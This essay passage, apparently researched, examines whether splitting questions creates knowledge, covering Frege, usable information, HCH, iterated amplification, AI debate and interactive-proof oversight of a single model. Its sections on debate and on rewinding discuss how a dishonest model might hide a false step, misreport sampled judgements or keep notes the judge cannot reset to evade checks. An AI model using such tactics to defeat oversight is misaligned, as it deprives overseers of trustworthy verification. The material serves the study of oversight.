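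Depth gives some odd results, though, as a measure of how much people learn. Levesque's puzzle is only one step above the bottom of the scale, yet more than four people in five miss it. The version with coloured blocks has the same depth as the version with people, so depth can't explain any effect the wording may have on how many people succeed. Depth measures how complicated the reasoning must be, but people may fail because they never start it.

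Arguments of depth 0 are a more serious problem. D'Agostino and Floridi give an example that goes from seven premises to a conclusion in eleven steps without making any further assumptions, and on their view it is uninformative. Yet few readers could see the conclusion just by looking at the premises. An argument of the same type with a thousand steps would still have depth 0, and someone who worked through it would surely learn something. Their theory identifies one source of difficulty in deduction but leaves out another, the length of the argument.

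### How a deduction can be both safe and fruitful

Gottlob Frege, who founded modern logic, had faced the same problem in arithmetic. Kant had held that analysing a concept only clarifies what we were already thinking in it. Frege argued in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884) that the truths of arithmetic follow from logic and definitions alone and still extend our knowledge. He wrote that the conclusions are contained in the definitions as plants are in their seeds, not as beams are in a house. We have to derive the conclusions to learn what they are, because taking the definitions apart isn't enough to reveal them.

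Frege also argued that some definitions can lead to new knowledge. A dull definition just combines features we already have names for, as the definition of "bachelor" combines "unmarried" and "man". A fruitful one, such as the definition of a continuous function, draws a new boundary, and we can't tell in advance what will follow from it.

An example from his earlier *Begriffsschrift* (1879) shows where new boundaries can come from. Replacing the first name in "Cato killed Cato" with a blank gives the concept of killing Cato, and replacing the second gives the concept of being killed by Cato. Replacing both gives the concept of killing oneself, which applies to many people unconnected to Cato. A person can understand the sentence without noticing this third pattern, but she needs it to infer that somebody killed himself.

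This bears on the hardest of the gaps described earlier, where a person lacks the concept she needs to pose the problem. She can get a new concept by splitting a thought she already had, without anyone supplying it. But she can form only concepts whose materials are already in the thought, so no way of dividing up "Cato killed Cato" would give her the idea of a continuous function.

The British philosopher Michael Dummett saw a conflict between two demands on deduction. It must be safe, so the truth of the premises has to guarantee the conclusion. It must also be useful, so a person has to be able to recognise the premises as true without yet recognising the conclusion. In a passage that D'Agostino and Floridi quote, Dummett complained that philosophers defend the safety of deduction by giving up its usefulness, because they claim that whoever recognises the premises has already recognised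 the conclusion. If so, anyone who accepted the axioms of a mathematical theory would know all its theorems, and the rest of mathematics would be a matter of writing them down, which he called nonsense.

His own solution, in the lecture *The Justification of Deduction*, is that we can often establish the same statement in two ways. Suppose an usher wants to know how many seats a theatre has. She could count them all, or she could count 12 rows with 15 seats in each and multiply to get 180. Her inference is safe because a full count would have given the same number, and useful because she didn't have to make one. The premises guarantee what a full count would show, but that doesn't mean she had already counted.

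### Information a limited reasoner can use

According to the argument from information theory, processing the sub-answers can't increase the information they contain about the world. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a related quantity that processing can increase.

They begin with a set V of prediction methods that an observer is able to use. Each method f takes some evidence x and assigns probabilities to the possible values of an unknown Y. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the average surprise she would suffer with the best method in V:

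H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y), over all f in V

The usable information in X about Y is the amount by which seeing X improves her best predictions:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible method, these measures are Shannon's entropy and mutual information. If V is smaller, usable information can be lower than mutual information, and processing X can increase the usable information.

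Suppose a lamp has a switch at each end of a staircase. The lamp is on when exactly one switch is up, and each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. Someone who can look at only one switch can't predict whether the lamp is on any better than by tossing a coin. Her uncertainty is one bit both before and after she looks, so the usable information is zero. An electrician then compares the switches and replaces one of them with a card that reads "same" or "different". By looking at the card, the observer learns whether the lamp is on, so the usable information is now one bit. The card didn't change the mutual information between the switches and the lamp, which was one bit from the start.

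Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text from the encrypted text, so by Shannon's measure both contain the same amount of information about the enemy's plans. In practice, she can predict almost nothing from the encrypted text, but a great deal once someone decrypts it.

Writers who use this measure disagree about how to describe the result. Xu and colleagues say that computation can create usable information, in violation of the data-processing inequality, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) follows them. *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since the inequality is a theorem about Shannon's measure and the lamp example shows that it does not hold for usable information.

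The choice of which methods belong in V matters more for decomposition. In the lamp example, somebody else compared the switches. If the observer could have compared them herself, and V includes everything she can do, then V already includes "compare the switches, then predict the lamp". The usable information was then one bit all along, and she gained nothing by making the comparison. So when a person works alone, splitting a question adds usable information only if V is limited to what she can do without splitting it. For Levesque's puzzle, V might be limited to what people conclude at a glance. That is a sensible choice if we want to know whether going through the cases helped, but the size of the gain then depends on where we draw the line between seeing an answer and working it out.

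In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) study what an observer with limited computing time can learn from a body of data as a whole. They imagine her looking for the shortest two-part description of the data, using only programs that run within her time limit. The first part is the program, which captures the patterns, and the second is whatever the program fails to predict. They call the length of the first part *epiplexity*. The second part counts as randomness for her, even if someone with more time could predict it.

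Epiplexity separates two ways in which computation can produce something that looks new. A good pseudorandom number generator turns a short key into a long string of digits. An observer without the key can neither predict the digits nor learn anything from them, so their epiplexity is low. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules, and recognisable objects emerge that move and collide in regular ways. An observer with unlimited time would just run the rules, but one with limited time does better to learn about the objects, and may end up with a larger program than the one that produced the data.

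Finzi and colleagues mention mathematicians who derive new results from axioms, and AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at board games by playing against itself, without human examples. Ordinary information theory seems to imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because the rules of the game and the training procedure are both short. Finzi and colleagues take this as evidence that the theory measures the wrong thing.

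Epiplexity is an amount of structure, and Finzi and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee that the structure will help with any particular task. It also depends on what the learner starts with. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) points out that a simulator can teach a model about market crises because the model sees only the simulated prices. If the model also gets the simulator's code, the epiplexity of those prices can collapse. Whether this happens presumably depends on how much the learner can work out from the code within her time limit. The rules of chess completely specify the game, but people who know them still have nearly everything to learn about playing it well.

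### Is this only making explicit what was implicit?

A critic can accept all of this and still reply that working through the parts has produced nothing new. Hempel took this view of mathematics. He wrote that a theorem adds nothing objectively new to the postulates, though it may be "psychologically new" to someone who hadn't realised what they implied.

Whether that is a good objection depends on what a person wants from splitting a question. She may want a true answer. Most people who meet Levesque's puzzle wrongly believe that the facts don't settle it, and going through the cases replaces that belief with a true one, even though the premises implied the answer all along. Or she may want a justified answer, in which case going through the cases gives her a proof even if she had already guessed "yes".

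She may also come to understand why the answer is "yes". If a friend just told her the answer, she wouldn't know why it makes no difference whether Anne is married, and she would be no better prepared for the same puzzle with coloured blocks.

The word "psychologically" also understates the difficulty. A more attentive person might have solved Levesque's puzzle at once, but attention won't help with arguments that no feasible procedure can check. D'Agostino and Floridi ask in what sense a conclusion is "contained" in the premises if nobody can derive it from them in practice.

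Hempel is right about something else, though. However long the solver thinks about the puzzle, she won't find out whether Anne is married.

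## Recursive decomposition among copies of one limited reasoner

The solver of Levesque's puzzle had to consider two cases, because only Anne's marital status was unknown. If twenty people's marital status were unknown, there could be over a million combinations, and the solver would probably lose track. Suppose she could hand cases to copies of herself, and each copy could hand work to further copies. No copy would be cleverer than she is or know any fact she doesn't. The strongest case for decomposition is that such a group can still answer questions that no member could work out in a lifetime.

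### A person who consults copies of herself

Researchers call the ideal version of this group HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Paul Christiano, who also proposed iterated amplification, defined it in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018). In his definition, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. When Hugh uses the machine, he is in effect asking a copy of himself, who can ask another copy, and so on.

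The definition allows Hugh to pass every question on unchanged, but then every copy does the same and no answer ever comes back. A reader called Vaniver suggested avoiding this by having Hugh answer the questions he can and split the ones he can't. If asked to prove a conjecture, Hugh might notice that he could prove it from three smaller results, and give one to each of three copies. One copy splits its result again, and a copy below it sees a proof at once. The copies then pass their proofs back up.

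Another reader pointed out that more than one machine can fit the definition. For example, a machine that always returns a message so persuasive that whoever reads it repeats it would fit, because Hugh would give the same answer after consulting it. Christiano agreed that HCH has a unique meaning only if every chain of questions ends, and that someone would have to rule out the bad solutions.

### A tree with four leaves

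Here is a question small enough to follow all the way down. Is there an x such that, for every y, "(x or y) and (x or not y)" is true? Both x and y can be either true or false. Seven copies can settle it:

- Is there an x that makes the formula true for every y? *Yes.*
  - Suppose x is true. Is the formula true for every y? *Yes.*
    - Suppose x is true and y is true. Is the formula true? *Yes.*
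    - Suppose x is true and y is false. Is the formula true? *Yes.*
  - Suppose x is false. Is the formula true for every y? *No.*
    - Suppose x is false and y is true. Is the formula true? *No, because "x or not y" is false.*
    - Suppose x is false and y is false. Is the formula true? *No, because "x or y" is false.*

The four copies at the bottom answer the leaf questions, which nobody splits further. Each puts two values into the formula and checks it. The two copies in the middle deal with "for every y", so each asks two questions and says "yes" only if both answers are "yes". The copy at the top deals with "there is an x", so she says "yes" if at least one answer is "yes".

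The whole formula is equivalent to "x", but none of the seven copies has to notice this.

Like the solver of Levesque's puzzle, the copies try both cases of every split. The number of branches doubles at each level, so a formula with n variables has 2ⁿ leaves, one for each row of its truth table. But each copy above the leaves does the same work as before, and each copy at a leaf still only has to fill in the values and check the formula.

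### Why such a tree reaches PSPACE

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the resources needed to solve them grow with the problem's size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. The class PSPACE limits working memory in the same way but doesn't limit time.

One person could work through the whole tree on a small sheet of paper. She follows a branch to a leaf, notes the answer, erases what she no longer needs, and tries the next branch. She only has to keep the current value of each variable and the results of the finished branches above her. The problem therefore needs little memory, but it can take a very long time. At one leaf a second, thirty variables would take her 34 years, and sixty would take more than twice the age of the universe.

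Formulas like this one, with "there is" and "for every" in front, are among the hardest problems in PSPACE, because a computer can quickly translate any other problem in the class into such a formula. A tree of copies that can settle all of these formulas can therefore settle everything in PSPACE. The class includes many questions about games, such as whether a player has a move that leaves her another good move after every reply.

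If each copy can do only as much work as P allows, and PSPACE is larger than P, then the group can solve kinds of problems that its members can't. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is larger, but this was still unproved when *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) appeared. The paper showed that a computation of t steps needs only roughly the square root of t in memory. The best earlier result, about fifty years old, saved far less memory. Williams describes one consequence of his result as "a little progress" on whether P and PSPACE differ.

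With deeper trees, the copies can solve problems not known to be in PSPACE. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* gives a proof that they can solve any problem in EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponentially many steps. The top copy asks what state the computer is in when it finishes. To find out what the computer does at step i, a copy asks about a few places in the computer's memory at step i − 1 and applies one rule. The numbers in these questions stay short, since one billion takes only ten digits to write, but the tree becomes as deep as the computation is long. If the copies can also send each other references to documents too long to read at once, they can settle any question that a computer can settle at all.

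These proofs replace the person with an ideal helper who makes no mistakes and can solve any problem in P. Multiplying a trillion numbers is in P, but no human could do it. The proofs therefore show how splitting a problem extends an ability, but not how much a group of people would achieve.

A reader asked paulfchristiano what ten levels of people could do if each person had one day and ten questions. He guessed that they might get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if they could pass references around, but added that most people are less optimistic. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. The reader replied that one day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus.

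### What the copy at the top learns

Information theory assumes logical omniscience, so by its measures the copy at the top of the formula tree learns nothing. Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the resources a computation needs bear on this assumption and on the nature of mathematical knowledge. With sixty variables, no individual could work out the answer from the formula.

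She ends up with a true answer and a good reason to believe it, if she trusts her copies to be as careful as she is. But she doesn't gain much understanding, because she knows only that one of two branches came back "yes" and couldn't explain why.

This shows that a closed decomposition can tell someone something she couldn't have worked out herself. No information came from outside, and every copy started with the same knowledge, yet none of them could reach the answer alone.

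### Factored cognition as a hypothesis

The words "there is" and "for every" in the formula specify both the subquestions and how to combine their answers. The question of whether a city should build a tram line specifies neither, and whether people can answer it by splitting it up is an empirical matter.

On its page *Factored Cognition*, the research organisation Ought uses that name for breaking sophisticated reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks". Harth states the idea as a hypothesis that every question splits into easier subquestions whose answers imply the answer to the original. The hope is that repeated splitting eventually reaches questions a smart person can answer in about fifteen minutes.

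Because Harth's version uses the word "each", one question that can't be split would in principle refute it, while no number of successes would prove it. Ought's version allows for the possibility that some kinds of reasoning split well and others badly. In its own trials with people, Ought tested how far reasoning can be split.

A problem halfway through a mathematics textbook looks like a hard case for decomposition. A student who reaches it has spent weeks on easier problems and developed habits of thought she may not be able to put into words. A newcomer with fifteen minutes would have to get those habits from what other newcomers write.

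Harth also explains how a failure of the hypothesis at only one level could stop progress. Suppose a model can answer very hard questions, and a person wants to use it to answer slightly harder ones. If those don't split into questions the model can handle, the person may get no further, even if much harder questions would have split easily.

### Amplification, step by step

Nobody has a billion copies of Hugh. Iterated amplification tries to get the benefit of the tree by training a model to stand in for the copies. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the central operation compactly. If M is a model and H is a human, Amp(M) is the procedure in which H answers a question with access to M. Training then repeatedly pushes M to imitate Amp(M). If the imitation ever became perfect, we would have:

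M(Q) = H's answer to Q, given access to M

This is the definition of Hugh's machine, so the training aims at HCH.

Christiano and colleagues run the procedure as a loop:

1. Split. The human takes a question and writes a subquestion that would help.
2. Delegate. The current model answers it. The human reads the answer and writes another subquestion, up to a fixed number.
3. Combine. The human uses the answers to answer the original question.
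4. Train. The model learns to give the combined answer directly, without seeing the subquestions.
5. Repeat with the improved model.

To save the human's time, another model learns to imitate the subquestions she asks and the final answers she gives, then produces most of the training examples.

At first the model answers at random, so the human can answer only what she could answer alone. The model learns to copy those answers. She can then split slightly harder questions into pieces the model can handle, and it learns to answer the harder questions too.

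If the loop were applied to logical formulas, the model would first learn to evaluate formulas with every value filled in. It would then learn to evaluate formulas with one open variable, because the human can split each into two that the model can already evaluate. After thirty such rounds, if each succeeds, the model could evaluate formulas with thirty open variables, though no training example would have required more than two subquestions.

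Harth describes the cycle with a human called Hannah and calls the training step "distillation". Distillation has to produce a model that is much faster than Hannah with her helper, only slightly less competent, and equally honest. Each amplification has to add more competence than each distillation loses.

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five toy problems, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. One problem closely resembles the formula tree. The model must sum a function over every string of six binary digits that matches a pattern such as 0∗∗1∗∗. The algorithm replaces the first star with 0, then with 1, and adds the two answers. A pattern of six stars would produce 64 leaves, but each training example removes only one star.

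The models learned all five tasks almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers. The loop needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting algorithm for each task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples. Teaching a model how to split problems can therefore take far fewer demonstrations than teaching it from solutions. The result shows that the loop can work when someone already has a good way to split the problem. As Christiano and colleagues say, it doesn't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

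### Who pays for the tree

If each copy asks q subquestions and the splitting goes d levels deep, the tree has qᵈ leaves. Ten subquestions per copy and nine levels give a billion leaves, and each additional level multiplies that number by ten.

Amplification never runs this tree. In place of the lower levels, it uses a model that has already learned to answer as they would. In the toy experiments, it called the models three to ten times per training example, which roughly doubled the computation per question. Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, the final model approximates "an exponentially large team" of copies of the human.

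This requires the model to learn a shortcut that reaches in one quick step the answer the tree would reach by brute force, and some problems may not have one. In Harth's example, an HCH tree could play perfect chess by searching every possible game, but a model trained by amplification could not do the same.

The PSPACE result has this problem too. It is impressive because no fast method seems able to settle all those formulas, but a trained model is itself a fast method. If PSPACE is larger than P, then however well the training goes, the model can't match the full power of the theorem's tree, which is too large to run in practice.

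That may still be a lot. Christiano and colleagues stress that the model needn't follow the human's way of splitting a problem, and may learn to treat the problem as a whole. A model trained on formulas might learn to recognize that the four-leaf example reduces to "x". They consider this freedom important because they think solving the parts of an interesting problem separately is often much less efficient than considering it whole.

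Training also requires practice questions that include the subquestions people will ask, as well as the questions they care about. The human must also be able to coordinate several copies of the model to get better answers than one copy gives alone. Christiano and colleagues consider this a modest requirement, because the copies can work one after another, have no office politics, and need only improve the answer a little. They also point out that organisations often outperform individuals, though members of an organisation, unlike copies of a model, usually know different things.

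### Alignment rather than capability

Despite these demands, Harth argues, the reason to split questions here is to keep the system aligned, meaning that it does what the people in charge of it intend, rather than to make it more capable, since developers have other ways to do that.

Harth starts with the training signal, noting that anyone can see who won a game of Go, however well the players play. But the results of long-term economic policy take years to arrive, so somebody has to judge the decisions in advance. A person can't do that reliably for a system more capable than she is. Under amplification, she judges with the system's help, and ideally every answer the system learns from can be traced to small steps that a person chose or approved.

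People who use decomposition to supervise a model need answers that come from reasoning they would endorse, even if the model could have found the same answers another way. Christiano writes that a version of HCH built from a prediction algorithm can't be more capable than the algorithm, and he suspects it would be less capable. He also thinks a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect her interests.

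### A crowd with an hour each, or one person with a century

Even with a perfect model, a tree of people might not think as well as one person with plenty of time. Harth compares a tree in which everyone has an hour with a single person who thinks for a hundred years, or about 877,000 hours. A tree with ten subquestions per person and seven levels contains over 1.1 million people, so it has more total time, but that time is divided into separate hours.

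The person with a century can switch between asking and answering as often as she likes. When a subquestion turns out to be confused, she can use what she learned to ask a better one. Someone with an hour can do this only a few times. Her copies give her complete answers, but only to the questions she thinks of within that hour.

Harth offers a simple model of why this matters. People ask better questions as they understand more, so the model assumes that each answer increases their understanding by a fixed proportion c. After t questions, their understanding has grown by a factor of (1 + c)ᵗ. If c is 10 percent, someone who asks twenty questions in her hour improves nearly sevenfold. If the person with a century gains only a thousandth as much from each question, or 0.01 percent, she improves about 22,000-fold after 100,000 questions, which is fewer than three a day. The model shows how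 many small gains can add up to more than a few large ones, but understanding may not grow at a constant rate, and the model leaves out how much a copy's complete answer is worth.

The crowd also has to put everything into words. A copy who spends her hour on a problem may develop a feel for it that she can't write down, and the person above her gets only the text. She may also leave out something important because she doesn't know what the rest of the tree is for. Referring to earlier work or questioning the same copy again would help with the missing context, but Harth doubts that either would help much with the rest. He tentatively concludes that such a tree would not be superintelligent unless it used brute force.

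The formula tree got its answer by brute force, which a trained model can't in general imitate, so the proofs about PSPACE don't answer Harth's objection. To answer it, a supporter would have to show that people with an hour each can find good subquestions for problems that don't come with instructions for splitting them.

### No copy has looked

The decomposition is closed however many copies there are, so it can't supply data that Hugh lacks. A billion copies can compare their guesses about how many pianos Chicago has and check one another's arithmetic, but finding the actual number requires someone to count the pianos.

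Amplification therefore needs access to outside information at the lowest level of subquestions, like the look-ups in the shuffling problem. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to work similarly. For example, a question might come with a hundred-page design document that no single person reads in full. Each copy looks at a small part, and the copies above them combine the findings to work out what the document implies about the design's risks. But if the engineers never tested the soil, dividing up the pages won't reveal whether it can bear the load.

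## Debate, where a stronger party supplies the parts

In amplification a person has to find the subquestions, but in debate an AI system supplies them. Two systems, Alice and Bob, defend different answers to a question. Alice splits her claim into smaller claims, Bob picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle alone. The decomposition is open for the judge because the split and nearly all the sub-answers come from systems that know more than she does.

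### A debate about prime numbers

There are six prime numbers up to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. Irving and colleagues describe a procedure for such questions in which Alice has to halve the range and give a count for each half. Bob then chooses which half to dispute.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
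| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 in 1 to 8, 3 in 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 1 in 9 to 12, 2 in 13 to 16 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 in 13 to 14, 1 in 15 to 16 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge works out that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. Apart from that, the judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up to the count in dispute.

Alice could not have avoided being caught by choosing different numbers for the halves. Two correct counts would add up to the correct total, so if her total is wrong, at least one of her halves is wrong too, and Bob can trace the error through smaller and smaller ranges. If she had said six, the correct total, she could have told the truth at every step. Because each round halves the range, a debate about the primes up to a billion takes only thirty rounds.

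Debates in ordinary language can follow the same pattern. Alice offers sub-claims meant to establish her claim, Bob disputes the one he thinks is weakest, and Alice defends it with further sub-claims. They repeat this until they reach a leaf question. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this naive recursive debate, because a dishonest debater can sometimes split a false claim so that nobody can find the false part.

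Irving and colleagues also give a looser example about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. The judge might be happy to stop there. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement might change the judge's mind, so the debate continues, even if she feels sure, until one debater gives up because nothing it could add would change her mind again. She may never hear about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, because neither debater needed to mention them.

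### One leaf instead of four

A debate needs to check only one leaf to find out whether there is an x such that, for every y, "(x or y) and (x or not y)" is true, while the seven copies in the earlier example had to check four.

Alice says there is such an x, so she has to name it, and she chooses "true". Her claim is supposed to hold for every y, so Bob may choose any y. Suppose he chooses "false". The judge fills in the two values, finds that the formula is true, and decides for Alice. If Alice had chosen "false" for x, Bob could have won with either value of y.

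The leaf alone doesn't prove much. The judge has seen that the formula is true when x is true and y is false, but she hasn't checked the case where both are true. She relies on Bob for that, because he would have made y true if that had made the formula false.

This inference fails if Bob plays badly. Suppose the formula is "x and y". No x makes it true for every y, so the right answer is "no". Alice tries "true" for x, and Bob should reply with "false" for y. If he says "true" instead, the judge correctly finds that the formula is true for those values and accepts the wrong answer, "yes".

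### The theorem and its assumptions

To find out how much a debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means that it can do only as much work as the class P allows. They then ask which questions this judge can settle as the debate gets longer:

| Who takes part | What the judge checks | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
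| The judge alone | The question itself | P |
| One adviser, who offers an argument x | Whether x proves the answer | NP |
| An adviser and an opponent, who replies with y | Whether x survives y | Σ₂P |
| Two debaters who keep alternating | The last step of the exchange | PSPACE |

NP is the class of questions for which a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. An adviser can convince a judge that a delivery van can visit forty towns in under 1,000 kilometres by showing her the route. He would find it harder to show her that the first player can force a win in a long game, because she would have to consider every reply. An opponent solves this by choosing the strongest reply.

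According to the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for whom debate with optimal play gives the right answer in a number of moves polynomial in the size of the question. The proof is short because every PSPACE question translates into a formula like the four-leaf one. Alice fills in the variables that follow "there is", and Bob fills in the others. With the right choices, Alice can always win if the formula is true, and Bob can always win if it is false. With sixty variables, the judge watches sixty choices and checks one leaf.

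The debaters still have to do the work that the judge avoids. To choose x correctly, Alice must know how the debate would end on each branch. She can work this out because the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that they play perfectly and that the judge is always right about the leaf.

Training real systems to play this way depends on a further claim by Irving and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. They call the comparison with PSPACE an analogy, and don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in that class.

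### When the honest debater has limited time

Because real debaters have limited time, a dishonest one might win by making claims that take too long to refute. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) design debates that an honest system can win in polynomial time, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power.

In one version, Alice writes out all of her reasoning, Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the reasoning takes T steps, the honest side needs roughly T log T steps, which is not much more than the reasoning itself takes. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the reasoning is. The protocol also allows cross-examination, in which the judge and the debaters question separate copies of a debater. Because the copies can't communicate, a false story is hard to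 keep consistent.

But these debates cover fewer questions, because a person must be able, at least in principle, to verify the answer by reading the whole argument. A question about a long contract qualifies, since a lawyer could check every clause given enough time. The PSPACE theorem covers counting the primes below 2¹⁰⁰⁰ one number at a time, but these debates don't, because nobody could write out the reasoning.

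Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for human raters who disagree. In their example, a researcher wants to combine the existing studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, leaving out those with clear flaws. Alice excludes a study and predicts that a person would find a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. Bob objects, so human raters look at the study. Alice wins the dispute if the share of raters who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

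This works well only if small errors in the predictions don't build up into a large error in the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require that if no judgement's probability changes by more than η, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K × η, for some number K. The number of human judgements then grows with K², however long the reasoning is.

The number of ratings doesn't grow, but it can still be very large. When K is 1, the constants in their written protocol require 192 × 150² × ln 100 ratings of the disputed step, or about 20 million, because the judge has to detect an error of 1/600 in Alice's estimate. A tighter proof might need far fewer, and their computer-checked version of the theorem uses different constants. The result shows how the number of ratings scales, but not how many a real debate would need.

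The debaters must also be able to predict human judgement very accurately on any question that might come up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a weaker requirement would suffice, and whether a similar method could cover reasoning too long for any person to check.

### Questioning a single adviser

Most people who use a language model have no second model arguing against it. But a single adviser can do more than NP suggests, because the judge can ask follow-up questions and choose them at random. A 1992 theorem shows that one adviser who answers such questions can convince a polynomial-time judge of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE.

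But Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that this theorem requires the task to be written out as mathematics. The theorem doesn't hold if some steps depend on a person's judgement, which nobody can write out that way. The debate theorem still holds in that case, which is one reason researchers brought in a second system.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* sets out conditions under which a person questioning a single model is justified in accepting its claim. The claim must be definitely true or false, and it must stay fixed during the review. A check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model says. Asking the model to explain itself may help the person decide what to check next, but it doesn't count as evidence.

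Three numbers describe each check:

- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly.
- c is the lowest chance that the person carries it out correctly.
- a is the lowest chance that an honest model gives an adequate response.

A false claim then passes a check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). The person starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by this bound after every pass. She rejects the claim at the first failure and accepts it if the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest risk she will take of accepting a false claim. She accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however the model adapts its answers. If the claim is true and the model is honest, she accepts it with probability at least the product of a × c over all the checks she needs.

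Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two 20 × 20 grids of numbers. A standard random test catches a wrong product at least half the time. With the paper's assumed values for a and c, a wrong product passes five tests about 3 percent of the time or less, and a right product passes all five at least 91 percent of the time. Nobody has measured whether people are that reliable.

Other claims are much harder to check this way. Suppose the model has written a conference schedule that must meet 100 requirements, and that Lee's keynote ends at 10:30 but Lee's panel starts at 10:15. If this is the only conflict, a random check falls on it one time in a hundred. With c at 0.9 and δ at 0.05, the organiser needs 332 passed checks in a row. If she makes a mistake in one of every ten checks, even a perfect schedule will almost certainly fail at some point. In a debate, an opponent who had noticed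 the conflict would point to it, and the organiser would only have to compare the two times.

The model's answers can also influence her later questions. If it talks at length about room bookings, she may never ask about speakers, and then passing her checks is weak evidence that the schedule has no conflicts. One remedy is to make each round a random check with a probability fixed before the round, and to follow the conversation in the other rounds. Only the random checks support the guarantee, so if one round in five is random, she needs 1,663 passes instead of 332.

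Chen and colleagues show that one adviser can be enough when the result doesn't depend on just a few judgements. Suppose a conclusion rests on thousands of human judgements and would stay the same if up to 5 percent of them changed. To get a false conclusion accepted, the model would have to misreport more than 5 percent of the judgements, and sixty random checks would miss every false report less than 5 percent of the time. Such checks can't work efficiently for every task. For example, a single failed requirement is enough to make the claim that a schedule has no conflicts false.

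Sampling works only if the model settles its answers before it learns which ones the judge will check. Otherwise it could answer those truthfully and lie about the rest. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) rely on the judge's control of the computer that runs the model. She saves the model's state once it has worked out its answers and restores that state before each question, so no reply can depend on what else she asked. This fails if the model can keep notes somewhere she doesn't reset. In a trial with an image classifier standing in for the human, the judge typically needed about 76 judgements, even for a computation that used 67 million.

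### Does the judge know the answer?

A judge who follows these procedures gets a verdict and a reason to trust it, but often doesn't learn why the answer is right. Irving and colleagues say that the reason for an answer may be the whole tree of possible arguments, and that the path the judge saw is only evidence about the tree. In the debate about primes, Bob's win showed the judge that seven was the wrong count, but it didn't establish that six was right.

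The case for calling such a verdict knowledge is that most of what people know comes from others. A patient knows her blood group because a laboratory told her, and she couldn't repeat the test herself. Philosophers call this testimony, and they generally accept that it can give us knowledge if the source is reliable and we have no good reason to doubt it. The judge in a debate seems better placed than the patient, because she has heard from an opponent with a strong incentive to expose mistakes and has checked the point that decided the dispute. If she understands the theorem, she can also explain why a false claim ought to lose.

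But the patient has a reason for trust that the judge may lack. When laboratories make mistakes, transfusions go wrong and people find out. If nobody can check the answers to the questions that matter, debates about them have no similar track record. The judge can compare verdicts with known answers only on easier questions, and has to assume that debate works the same way on harder ones.

The judge also can't tell from the debate whether it went well. When Bob chose the wrong value for "x and y", she saw a true formula, just as she did when Alice was right.

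Even when a judge's error rates are guaranteed to be low, most of the claims she accepts can be false. Suppose a single adviser makes 1,000 claims and only 10 are true. A judge who accepts 91 percent of true claims and 5 percent of false ones will accept about 9 true claims and 50 false ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* warns that the evidence score is not the probability that the claim is true. To know how far to trust a claim she has accepted, the judge also needs some idea of how often the adviser is right.

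The judge's verdict is best regarded as knowledge when she has independent grounds for thinking that true answers tend to win debates on that kind of question. The theorem gives her such grounds only as far as its assumptions hold. Without such grounds, she might still be using a reliable procedure, but she couldn't justify her trust in it to a doubter. Philosophers disagree about whether reliability alone is enough for knowledge.

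Even then, the judge knows that the answer is right without understanding why. The same is true of people who use the system after training, and they see even less than she did. Irving and colleagues note that nobody has to run the debate at that stage, so users may receive only an answer from a system that debate has trained to be honest.

### What people must get right at the leaves

Trusting debates would require evidence about the judges. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, work out what this evidence might look like in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system is safe. Theirs concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company, in a data centre with no outside connection, where a few errors could not cause unacceptable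 harm.

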